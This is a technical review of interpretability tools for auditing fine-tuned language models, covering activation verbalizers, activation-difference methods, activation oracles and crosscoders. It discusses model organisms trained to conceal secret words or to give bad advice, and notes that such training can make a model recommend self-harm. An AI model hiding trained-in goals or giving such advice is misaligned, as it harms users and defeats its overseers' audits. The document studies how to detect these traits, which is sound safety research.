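Ministral averaged 0.68 on these questions when given the input text directly, so the cross-family verbalizer was failing even at text inversion. If someone used it to compare Llama with Ministral, the explanations would differ greatly, nearly all because the verbalizer could not decode Llama's activations.

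*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) got much better results with a more elaborate translation. A separate network, the adapter, converts each target activation into a series of vectors that the verbalizer receives in place of words. In the first stage of training, the verbalizer stays frozen while the adapter learns from 469,000 examples to make it reproduce the text up to the activation. In the second stage, the adapter and a low-rank adapter on the verbalizer train together on 950,000 questions and answers. A new target model then needs only a new adapter for each layer of interest, and the trained verbalizer stays unchanged.

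With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, a Llama verbalizer scored 0.379 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, and a Qwen3-4B verbalizer scored 0.369. The Qwen verbalizer scored 0.346 when it had learned the task on Qwen's own activations and only the adapter was new. An activation oracle built from Llama scored 0.362. Qwen3-4B also scored between 0.354 and 0.377 when reading activations from two Gemma models and the much larger Yi-1.5-34B. A 4-billion-parameter verbalizer needed less than half the training time per epoch of a 12-billion-parameter model reading its own activations.

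A verbalizer can therefore read activations across model families, but the test only measures whether it recovers information about the input, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage. This suits the paper's aim of recovering what an activation encodes, though it reveals little about the target model's state beyond the text. The first stage of training is also text inversion, so every model's adapter has to produce the same output for a given text. This rewards adapters for making different models' activations look alike and treats differences between the models as noise, which is a problem when comparing models on identical inputs. Using a separate adapter for each model also means that part of the verbalizer changes along with the target.

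Two fine-tuned versions of one model don't have this problem, because a single adapter trained on the original can work for both. With unrelated models, the method is better for checking whether both represent the same facts about a text than for discovering unexpected differences.

A linear map can also carry some meaning between model families. In a small informal test, ridge regression on Wikipedia sentences produced a map from activations at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B to activations at layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma verbalizer explained 45 mapped directions, each representing a concept in Qwen. Its explanations resembled the Qwen verbalizer's explanations of the same directions more than the Qwen verbalizer's explanations of other directions. But details changed. For example, the Gemma verbalizer described a direction for preparing food as one for preparing mushrooms.

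The average cosine between mapped and real activations was 0.868 on held-out sentences. This gives a normalised squared error of 0.26, which would equal an activation shift of 0.53 with a variance of 0.5. The mapping alone would distort an activation several times as much as a light fine-tune does on neutral text. Such a map may be good enough to compare broad topics, but not to look for small differences.

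### Why models read themselves better

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a model explains itself better than other models can. The researchers fine-tuned several models to describe directions that a sparse autoencoder found in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. To score a description, they had another model use it to predict how strongly the direction would be active on each word of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, times 100. After training, they also tested the explainers on whole activations and on differences between one model's activations on two inputs, neither of which the explainers had trained on.

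| Model writing the descriptions | New directions of the trained kind | Whole activations | Activation differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained map | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained map | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

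Models closely related to the target did nearly as well as the target. The instruction-tuned version scored two or three points lower, which fits the finding that verbalizers still work after light fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B did much worse, and so did the 70-billion-parameter Llama, even though it is about nine times the target's size. On whole activations, both scored below the 40.7 reached by a simple method that copies the description of the most similar training direction.

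One possible reason is that a model can guess well about itself because it draws on the same stored knowledge. Another is that it already uses the format of the activations. The two 70B rows support the second explanation. Both involve the same model with the same knowledge, but in one of them the linear map had first learned to predict the large model's activations from the small model's on the same text, which raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

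Self-explanation also needed less data. With 1,024 training examples per layer, Llama reached 71% of its final performance, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own. The advantage doesn't extend to every task. In predicting how removing a hint from a prompt would change Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answer, a trained Qwen3-8B was right 33% of the time and the Llama model itself 18%. The explainer gets only text in that task, not activations, so a stronger general model can do better even when it is explaining a different model.

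These results seem to conflict with *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, which found that verbalizers performed about as well on another model's activations as on their own. The table suggests that both can be right, because performance depends on how familiar the vectors are. With a pre-trained map, the 70B model matched the target's own score on the kind of direction it was trained on (45.2 against 45.1), but scored well below it on unfamiliar kinds of vector. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests the kind of activations its adapters were trained on. A fine-tuned model's activations are unfamiliar, so a verbalizer from the target's own family is the safer choice for auditing one.

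Each model probably needs its own verbalizer when one has been heavily retrained, as Qwen2.5-Coder was, or when the models come from different families. The explanations will then also reflect differences in the verbalizers' knowledge and writing style. To estimate the effect of these differences, one can first compare the verbalizers on claims that anyone can check against the text, such as its language or subject. If one verbalizer gets these right 80% of the time and the other 50%, a similar gap in how often they mention suspicion or deceit is no evidence that the models differ.

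## Explaining the difference between two models' activations

An auditor who explains two models' activations separately has to find the difference herself, in two paragraphs that mostly describe the same text. On neutral text, fine-tuning usually changes an activation by less than an explanation leaves out, so the difference may appear in neither paragraph. Instead, she can subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and explain only what remains. For a text x and a token position p, this activation difference is

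Δₚ(x) = hₚ(x; fine-tuned) − hₚ(x; original)

### What the subtraction removes

Anything that both models represent equally strongly cancels out. Take the model fine-tuned on false reports that the ferry to Gotland has a green hull, and suppose that an activation had only three entries, for how strongly it represents a ferry, Sweden and the colour green. With invented numbers, the sentence about the nine o'clock ferry might give:

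| | Ferry | Sweden | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Original model | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the fine-tuned model's activation, green is a faint addition to a description of a ferry. In the difference, the ferry cancels and only green and Sweden remain. Sweden remains because fine-tuning slightly weakened it in this example. Subtraction therefore makes text inversion much harder but doesn't rule it out, since part of the text remains wherever fine-tuning changed how strongly the model represents it.

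The difference also gets larger before the verbalizer reads it, because natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and activation oracles both rescale the vectors they receive. With an activation shift of 0.1 and a variance of 0.5, the difference is about 22% as long as the activation, so rescaling makes it about 4.5 times as long. This helps the verbalizer detect small changes, but it also removes the information about their size. If two models are nearly identical at some position, their difference is mostly noise, but the verbalizer still receives it at full length and describes it. An auditor should therefore measure the shift before reading the explanation.

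Another problem is that verbalizers are trained on whole activations. All of a model's activations share a component that cancels in the difference, so the verbalizer receives a kind of vector it wasn't trained on. One solution is to use simpler tools that need no training.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, combined several such tools into a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they compute the activation difference at each of the first five tokens and average it over the samples:

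δ̄ⱼ = (Δⱼ(x₁) + Δⱼ(x₂) + … + Δⱼ(x₁₀₀₀₀)) / 10,000

Subtraction removes what the two models have in common, and averaging the differences then removes most of what varies with the text. This leaves a constant offset that is present in the fine-tuned model's activations whatever it is processing. If the ferry model represents green only when the text mentions the ferry, green will almost vanish from the average. It will show up only if the model also represents green hulls while processing unrelated text, such as a page about tax law.

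The researchers then read each of the five averages with the logit lens and with Patchscopes. The Patchscopes prompt has lines that repeat a token, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The method replaces the activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ̄, and the model's next-token predictions show which tokens fit the vector. The example tokens can influence the result, so the researchers use three prompts and keep only tokens that rank highly with all of them. Another language model chooses the multiple that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

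The researchers then steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ̄ to its activations at every token while it responds to twenty everyday requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They use the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When steered, it responded to the joke request with "a cozy cat coffee". A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice responded to the same request with advice to triple the risk, and its Patchscopes tokens included "stocks" and "investments".

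Finally, an agent based on GPT-5 tries to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It receives the tokens and one steered and one normal response to each request, and it may send a few prompts to both models. A second language model, given the true purpose, grades the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. For comparison, a black-box agent receives only normal responses and may send up to 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six were Taboo organisms and one was the cat lover. The other six were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Such training sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by recommending self-harm. Researchers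 call this emergent misalignment.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens makes a large difference, and the black-box agent's results show that lucky guessing isn't the reason. But a grade of 2 requires very little. If a model had learned false facts about cakes, saying that the training was about baking is enough. The 91% is therefore roughly how often the agent identified the topic, and it got the details right much less often.

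The clues also seem easy to interpret. With a weaker agent that doesn't reason before answering, the lens still led to a grade of at least 2 for 97% of the organisms in a single run, while the black-box agent's rate fell to 12%.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

A model has no obvious use for a representation of cakes when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues suspect the offset is a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning documents share a topic, so a model can predict them better by representing that topic all the time.

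To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's values, but only along the direction of δ̄:

h̃ = P h_orig + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. Resetting the part along δ̄ made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the offset was helping them there. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if they had overfitted. The Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but by about as much as when the researchers reset other directions, so its result is little evidence for or against overfitting.

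If a narrow training set causes the traces, a more varied one should weaken them. The researchers added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents. A tenth as much web text as synthetic text weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2.

Mixing in ordinary text also made the models learn the false facts less well. The effect was largest for Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the baseline with the smallest addition of ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether mixing hid the trace of what that model had learned or just prevented some of the learning. The loss was much smaller for the Qwen and Gemma models, so they are better evidence that a model can learn false facts without constantly representing their topic.

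Mixing in unrelated chats had a milder effect on organisms trained on bad advice. It weakened their traces, but the organisms remained nearly as misaligned, and the agent with the lens still got better grades than the black-box agent with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues also looked for traces of broader training. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of the chat training. The one possible exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where a grader considered seven Chinese tokens relevant. Models adapted to describe medical, food or satellite images had faint traces of that training. When the researchers subtracted a pretrained model from an organism built on its chat version, the agent identified the false facts about as well as before, even though the difference now included all the chat training, which was larger and more varied than the fine-tuning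 on false facts.

Given these findings, a verbalizer in any comparison based on model organisms may be picking up a trace that realistic training wouldn't leave. Success rates on narrowly trained organisms are therefore probably higher than they would be after a company's ordinary training, where a hidden aim would be one of many things the model learned.

### Giving the difference to an activation oracle

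Karvonen and colleagues used the same agent and grading scheme but replaced the lens with an activation oracle. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on each of the three kinds of bad advice, which gave six models. They used ordinary chats for half of the training data to avoid the artificial traces.

The oracle received the activation differences at the first ten tokens of the request for a barista joke, and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" It had never been trained on activation differences. The agent received ten of the oracle's answers and then tried to identify the fine-tuning.

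The oracle and the lens both averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly better than the black-box agents. The oracle is easier to use. The researchers wrote one question for it and never adjusted the wording, whereas the lens needs about 100 trial responses to find the right steering strength.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher grades were possible. Only one of the six models, the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, gave a substantial share of misaligned answers to general questions (18%). This would explain the lack of 5s better than the lack of 3s, because an agent earns a 3 by naming the topic and hinting that something is off about the training. Something is off about training on bad medical advice even if the model behaves well on every other subject.

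### Word analogies as a test of subtraction

Before using NLAs to explain differences between models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked whether arithmetic on activations carries over to the explanations. They used a classic test for word vectors, in which king − man + woman should give something close to queen.

An analogy has the form w₁ : w₂ :: w₃ : w₄, for example Baghdad : Iraq :: Paris : France. The researchers ran the original model on each word separately and computed

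h(w₂) + h(w₃) − h(w₁)

which here is Iraq plus Paris minus Baghdad. The verbalizer explained the result, and they checked whether it named the fourth word, France. They built 30,176 such combinations from a standard set of analogies about capitals, currencies, family members, verb forms and similar topics.

Single explanations at the position of the word itself named the target in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. They mentioned the second word in 27% to 34% of cases and the third in 45% to 78%, but almost never mentioned the first, which had been subtracted.

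The verbalizer might reach "France" just by elaborating on "Paris", so the researchers ran two controls. The first used only explanations that mentioned neither added word, and the rate rose to between 91% and 95%. The second used only analogies for which the third word's activation never led the verbalizer to the target, and the rate was still 77% to 82%. At later tokens, the smaller models did worse and relied more on the third word.

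This is good evidence that the verbalizers respond to the sum as a whole. A useful further control would leave out the subtraction. If Iraq plus Paris already gave "France" most of the time, the subtraction would contribute little.

The differences used to compare models are also less like ordinary activations than these sums are. Suppose every activation is a shared component m plus something specific to the word. An analogy adds two activations and subtracts one, which leaves m + m − m = m, so the result still looks like an ordinary activation. A difference between two models leaves m − m = 0, which removes the shared component. The analogy test therefore shows that verbalizers can handle addition and subtraction, but it doesn't test them on vectors without m.

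### Secret words from prompts that don't ask for them

The more direct test used twenty Taboo organisms for each of four models. Prompts that demanded the secret word had given the best results for plain activations, but here Blasi Núñez and colleagues used twenty neutral requests, such as one for a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse. They subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's and had the original model's NLA explain the difference at each token four times.

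The NLAs recovered the secret word for most organisms. The best positions were before the user's message, in the formatting tokens and the fixed instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B did best at the formatting tokens around the instruction, and Gemma-3-27B did best at the formatting tokens around the user's turn. Gemma-3-12B had the weakest results overall, and its signal was mostly at the word "a" in the instruction.

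At these positions, the activation can't depend on the user's message, so an auditor could look for the secret without thinking of a suitable prompt or letting the fine-tuned model write anything. This fits the finding that narrow training leaves a constant offset, which appears even on unrelated text. The result may therefore depend on the same artificial narrowness.

The twenty organisms provide only twenty distinct observations at such a position. Within the user's message, the rates were lower, mostly under 30%, but more even across organisms. The start of the assistant's turn was the least informative part, although in other experiments it was the best place to read the secret from plain activations. The difference may be due to the prompts, since those experiments asked for the secret, while here the model was about to write a poem or plan a party.

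The secret word and words that suggest concealment tended to appear in explanations at different positions. The researchers suspect that explanations are too short for both, so the stronger concept crowds out the weaker one. An auditor who read only one position might learn that the model was hiding something, or might see the word "moon", without connecting the two.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues don't report the same test on plain activations, so it is unclear how much the subtraction helped. Running the same NLAs on the organisms' plain activations for the neutral prompts would show this.

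### The exceptions, "book" and "song"

In the cross-organism control, wrong words were rare apart from "book" and, less often, "song". For Qwen, "book" appeared in at least one of the four explanations for 40% of the differences from organisms with other secrets. If the four explanations were independent, about 12% of individual explanations contained the word.

This may be because "book" and "song" both name kinds of text, and NLA explanations usually begin by naming the kind of text. A verbalizer that can extract little from a vector may default to naming one. If so, an auditor should also distrust other genre words, such as "letter" or "recipe", in the explanation of a difference.

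The difference also depends on which model is subtracted. All the Taboo organisms learned the same game, so subtracting the original model from one of them leaves both the game and its word. Subtracting the ship organism from the moon organism would cancel most of the game and leave mainly the two words, "moon" with a plus sign and "ship" with a minus sign. An auditor who has several versions of a model can therefore choose which changes to ignore by choosing which version to subtract.

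### Training an NLA on differences

Since unfamiliarity is part of the problem, Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained two of the NLAs further. They used the differences for six Taboo organisms, together with a larger number of word analogies so that the NLAs wouldn't lose that ability. For an explanation of a vector z, the reward was

r = −MSE(z, ẑ) + α · m

Here ẑ is the reconstruction of z from the explanation, and m is 1 if the explanation contains the secret word (or the fourth word of the analogy) and 0 otherwise. Setting α = 1 gave the best results.

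On seven organisms whose words were not in the training set, the Qwen NLA named the secret in 9.2% of its explanations before training and 35.8% after, averaged over all token positions. This test used prompts that demanded the secret, while the earlier experiment used neutral ones.

The NLA had evidently become better at getting words from the differences, though it still rarely named "flag" or "flame". If it had only learned to write more common nouns, the rates for wrong words would have risen too, but most of them stayed below 2%. The exception was "snow", which now appeared in up to 12.6% of the explanations for other organisms.

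The NLA for Gemma-3-12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%, mostly on words it could already sometimes name. It had far less to learn from. Its Taboo training used only the word "a" in the instruction, so its 840 training examples contained just six distinct differences.

The reward also made the Qwen NLA use words suggesting concealment less often, by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 points at one position. An auditor may care more that a model is hiding something than which word it is hiding, but the bonus rewarded only the word. With α = 0.5, the NLA instead described a guessing game at almost every position, whatever the organism's secret was. That description is true of all the organisms, so it can't help to tell them apart.

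It is also unclear whether the training would help with anything besides single words. Models that give bad advice are a better test, because their training changed a broad tendency.

### Comparing the methods on misaligned models

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the three bad-advice organisms built on Qwen2.5-7B to compare the other methods with NLAs that had not had the extra training. The same kind of agent read the output of each method, and a grader scored its conclusion five times per organism. Only the black-box agent could send prompts to the models, up to a limit of five. The table gives mean grades out of 5, with standard deviations.

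| Organism | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 ± 0.54 | 4.73 ± 0.39 | 2.93 ± 0.13 | 1.93 ± 0.65 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 ± 0.13 | 2.00 ± 0.21 | 2.80 ± 0.40 | 1.87 ± 0.27 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 ± 0.75 | 2.80 ± 0.40 | 2.27 ± 0.25 | 1.60 ± 0.57 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The ranking of the methods by mean grade is uncertain, because different methods did well on different organisms. The oracle had the best grade for financial advice but did worse than the NLA on medical advice. The lens led the oracle by about 0.4 points on average, but with only three organisms, the standard error of that lead is about 0.5. The NLA's lead over the black-box agent is more convincing, because it was between 0.67 and 1.00 points for every organism.

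The researchers attribute the NLA's lower grades to the style of its explanations, which typically open with a label for the genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention the subject only in passing. Similar labels appeared in nearly all the explanations, while the subject of the fine-tuning appeared in only some of them. The agent treated the labels as the main finding and rarely concluded that the model was misaligned.

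This seems plausible, and it suggests an easy fix. If the agent also saw explanations for several unrelated fine-tunes, it could ignore the labels that appear in all of them. If its grades then improved, that would confirm that the NLA's explanations contained the information and the agent had overlooked it.

But the methods also had different inputs. The lens averages over thousands of texts and shows the agent how the model behaves when steered, which may reveal bad advice more clearly than any description. The lens and the oracle read the middle layer, while the NLA can only read layer 20 of Qwen's 28. The grades are therefore for complete procedures, and we can't tell from them which tool best interprets a given vector.

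The lens and the oracle did much better here than in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, where both averaged about 2. That experiment used different models, but it also used different training data, half of which was ordinary chats. One would expect the lower grades there if much of the success on narrowly trained organisms depends on their artificial traces.

### What a described difference adds and what it leaves out

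The main advantage of subtracting one model's activations from the other's before explaining them is precision. Two separate explanations are both noisy, and that noise can easily hide a small change in the model. The subtraction is exact, so only the description of the difference is noisy. This makes subtracting first better suited to finding a weak, constant change on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

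However, the explanation of a difference probably covers only what fine-tuning added. In the analogy test, the verbalizers almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In the ferry example, the explanation would probably mention green but not that Sweden had become weaker. This could be a serious problem in an audit. If fine-tuning made a model stop representing a request as dangerous, the difference would point away from danger, and the verbalizer might write about something unrelated. Explaining each model's activation separately could reveal the loss, because "dangerous" would appear for the original model and not for the fine-tuned one. The auditor can also have the verbalizer explain the original model's activation minus the fine-tuned model's.

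Separate explanations also preserve the context. "A nine o'clock departure aboard a green ship" links the colour to the ferry, while an explanation of the difference might contain only "green". The auditor can also check the departure time against the text to see whether the verbalizer is working. She has no such check when explaining a difference, because the subtraction removes most of the information about the text. A fluent description of noise would look much like a real finding, so she depends more on comparisons with other fine-tuned models.

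An explanation of the difference between two models' activations also cannot show that the models agree, because the verbalizer will describe whatever difference remains, however small. Agreement can be seen by explaining each model's activations separately and finding that both explanations contain the same claims.

It therefore makes sense to use the two methods in sequence. The auditor can first explain differences on many neutral texts to get a list of candidates, such as "green" or "risky investments". She can then choose texts on which each candidate should matter and explain each model's activations separately. If "green" appears in the explanations for the fine-tuned model but not the original on texts about the ferry, she has learned both what changed and where the change applies.

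Explaining the difference works best when fine-tuning changed one thing. Months of varied training change a model in many ways, and a single difference vector adds all of those changes together. A short explanation can cover only a few of them, so researchers also train dictionaries that split the activations, or the differences between them, into separate concepts.

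## How crosscoders separate shared from model-specific features

A single difference vector combines many changes, which a sparse dictionary can help separate. The dictionary is a long list of directions, each meant to represent one concept, and almost any activation can be built by adding a few of them together. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary for two models that gives each concept one direction in the original model and one in the fine-tuned model. If one of the two directions has shrunk to zero, the concept seems to belong only to the other model. The first crosscoders found thousands of such concepts, but many of them may have been present in both models.

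### Sparse dictionaries

An activation with a few thousand entries can represent far more than a few thousand concepts, because only a few concepts matter at any one token. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts in use. The directions overlap a little, so a single entry of the activation usually has no clear meaning.

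A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns these directions from a large collection of activations. It turns an activation h into a list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

h̃ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each dⱼ is a direction, known as a decoder vector, and b is a constant that doesn't depend on the text. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its own decoder vector and a strength that varies from token to token. Training minimises

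‖h − h̃‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second part, the sparsity penalty, increases with every latent in use, so training leaves most strengths at zero. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts, so researchers work out afterwards what a latent stands for, mostly by reading the texts on which its strength is highest.

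Training a separate dictionary on each of two models produces two lists of latents, with no record of which latents correspond.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided the matching problem by training one dictionary on both models. The two models process the same text, which gives a pair of activations, h_orig and h_ft, at the same token. The crosscoder computes each latent's strength from the pair:

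fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ,orig · h_orig + eⱼ,ft · h_ft + cⱼ)

The vectors eⱼ and the number cⱼ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The same strengths then go into two reconstructions, each with its own decoder vectors:

h̃_orig = f₁d₁,orig + f₂d₂,orig + … + b_orig

h̃_ft = f₁d₁,ft + f₂d₂,ft + … + b_ft

The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and charges for both decoder vectors:

‖h_orig − h̃_orig‖² + ‖h_ft − h̃_ft‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,orig‖ + ‖dⱼ,ft‖)

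A crosscoder links the two models by giving each latent one strength that they share. A latent represents the same concept in both models if it contributes to their activations on the same tokens, even if the two models use different directions for it.

To see which model a latent belongs to, one compares the lengths of its two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm is

Δⱼ = ½ × [(‖dⱼ,ft‖ − ‖dⱼ,orig‖) / max(‖dⱼ,ft‖, ‖dⱼ,orig‖) + 1]

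It is 0 if only the original model uses the latent, 0.5 if both vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it.

In the invented example of the green ferry, with entries for ferry, Sweden and green, the original model's activation was (5, 3, 0) and the fine-tuned model's was (5, 2, 1). A crosscoder could rebuild both exactly with three latents:

| Latent | Strength | Original model's vector | Fine-tuned model's vector | Relative norm |
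| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferry | 5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Sweden | 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.67, 0) | 0.33 |
| Green | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |

The ferry latent is shared, and the green latent exists only in the fine-tuned model. The Sweden latent falls in between, because fine-tuning weakened it without removing it. In later work on crosscoders, a latent counts as shared if its relative norm is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if it is above 0.9. A latent can count as exclusive even if the original model's vector is up to a fifth as long as the fine-tuned model's.

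The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors, which can push one of them all the way to zero. Penalizing the length of the two vectors joined end to end, √(‖dⱼ,orig‖² + ‖dⱼ,ft‖²), would rarely do this. Suppose the fine-tuned model's vector has length 1. Giving the original model a vector of length 0.1 would raise the joined length by only 0.005, so the penalty would do little to remove it. The same vector raises the sum of the lengths by 0.1, twenty times as much. With the sum, a small vector disappears unless it noticeably improves the reconstruction, which makes the exclusive latents easy to identify.

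### Three clusters of latents

Lindsey and colleagues used the crosscoder for model diffing, the study of how two related models differ internally. The name comes from software, where programmers review a new version by looking at the lines that changed. A fine-tuned model shares most of its structure with the original, so the changes might be much easier to understand than the whole model.

Researchers trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The relative norms of each latent's two decoder vectors fell into three clear clusters: latents specific to the base model, latents specific to the fine-tuned model, and shared latents. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own. In almost all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed the same way. In a few thousand, they were unrelated or opposed, and the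 researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts from the base model in new ways.

Some of the exclusive latents made sense. For instance, several base-model latents represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have. But Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, and they presented the results as preliminary.

A few days later, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three clusters in an open model. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder with 16,384 latents, trained on 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chats. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. One of the chat latents appeared to respond to the end of an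 instruction, just before the assistant's reply. A typical shared latent marked the end of an acronym in brackets.

Crosscoders can compare more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow concepts across snapshots from a single model's pretraining.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, examined why the exclusive latents were so hard to interpret. In Anthropic's models, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. If a latent reduces the error by 3 in each model that uses it, at a penalty of 1 per model, a latent shared by two models has a net benefit of 4 and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 2. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent therefore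 has to be useful more often to get one, which is possible if it merges several concepts.

Their experiment with artificial data supports this. Exclusive latents were active unusually often when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. Competition for space in the dictionary explains why a latent might represent a mixture of concepts, but it doesn't show whether the other model lacks those concepts.

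### How the penalty creates false differences

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) investigated that question in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained a larger crosscoder on the same two Gemma models, with 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 entries. By the relative norm, 3,176 latents were chat-only. They identified two ways the sparsity penalty could make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model.

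They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with a size of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and suppose λ is 0.6. Take the latent's strength as 1, so that the length of each decoder vector is the size of its contribution. For the base model, the options include:

| Length of the base model's vector | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
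| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The loss is lowest when the base model's vector is zero. The chat model's vector also shrinks, but only from 1.0 to 0.7, because the concept is large enough there that representing it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. The relative norm is therefore exactly 1, although the base model represents the concept at almost a third of the chat model's size. The concept is still in the base model's activation, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

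The other error, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept identically, with a size of 1, but on partly different tokens. In a sample, it appears in both models on 60 tokens, in the chat model alone on 30 and in the base model alone on 10. An informative dictionary would have a shared latent for the 60 tokens and an exclusive latent for each of the other two groups. The crosscoder can instead use two latents, a chat-only one for 90 tokens and a base-only one for 70.

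Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, and their penalties are equal:

three latents: λ × (60 × 2 + 30 + 10) = 160λ

two latents: λ × (90 + 70) = 160λ

The second dictionary also leaves room for another concept, so training may favor it. But the second dictionary's chat-only latent is actually specific to the chat model on only 30 of the 90 tokens.

Because the penalty adds the two lengths, splitting a shared latent into two exclusive ones doesn't increase it. With the joined length, the penalty on each of the 60 common tokens would be 1.41λ for a shared latent and 2λ for a pair of exclusive ones. Adding the lengths makes exclusive latents easy to find, but it also helps to create false ones.

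Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind in their crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only latent pointing in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. Some pairs were almost never active together, so the models apparently represent those concepts similarly but use them in different contexts. The models do differ, but it would be wrong to say that the base model lacks the concept.

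### Latent Scaling

To find out which chat-only latents were genuine, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's strengths and its chat decoder vector, and measures how much of that pattern is present in each model. For vectors yᵢ from one of the models, it finds the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ,chat − yᵢ‖²

The solution is

β = Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ) (dⱼ,chat · yᵢ) / (‖dⱼ,chat‖² Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ)²)

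In the simplest version, which Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe, the yᵢ are the model's activations. The ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

is then near 0 if only the chat model contains the pattern and near 1 if both contain it equally. Unlike the decoder norms, β carries no penalty, so nothing pushes it towards zero.

The full test computes two ratios because the two kinds of error leave the concept in different places. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the base model's reconstruction error. To compute the first ratio, the test fits the latent to each model's reconstruction error, after adding the latent's contribution back to the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the concept has size 0.3 in the base model's error and 1.0 in the chat model's, so the ratio is 0.3.

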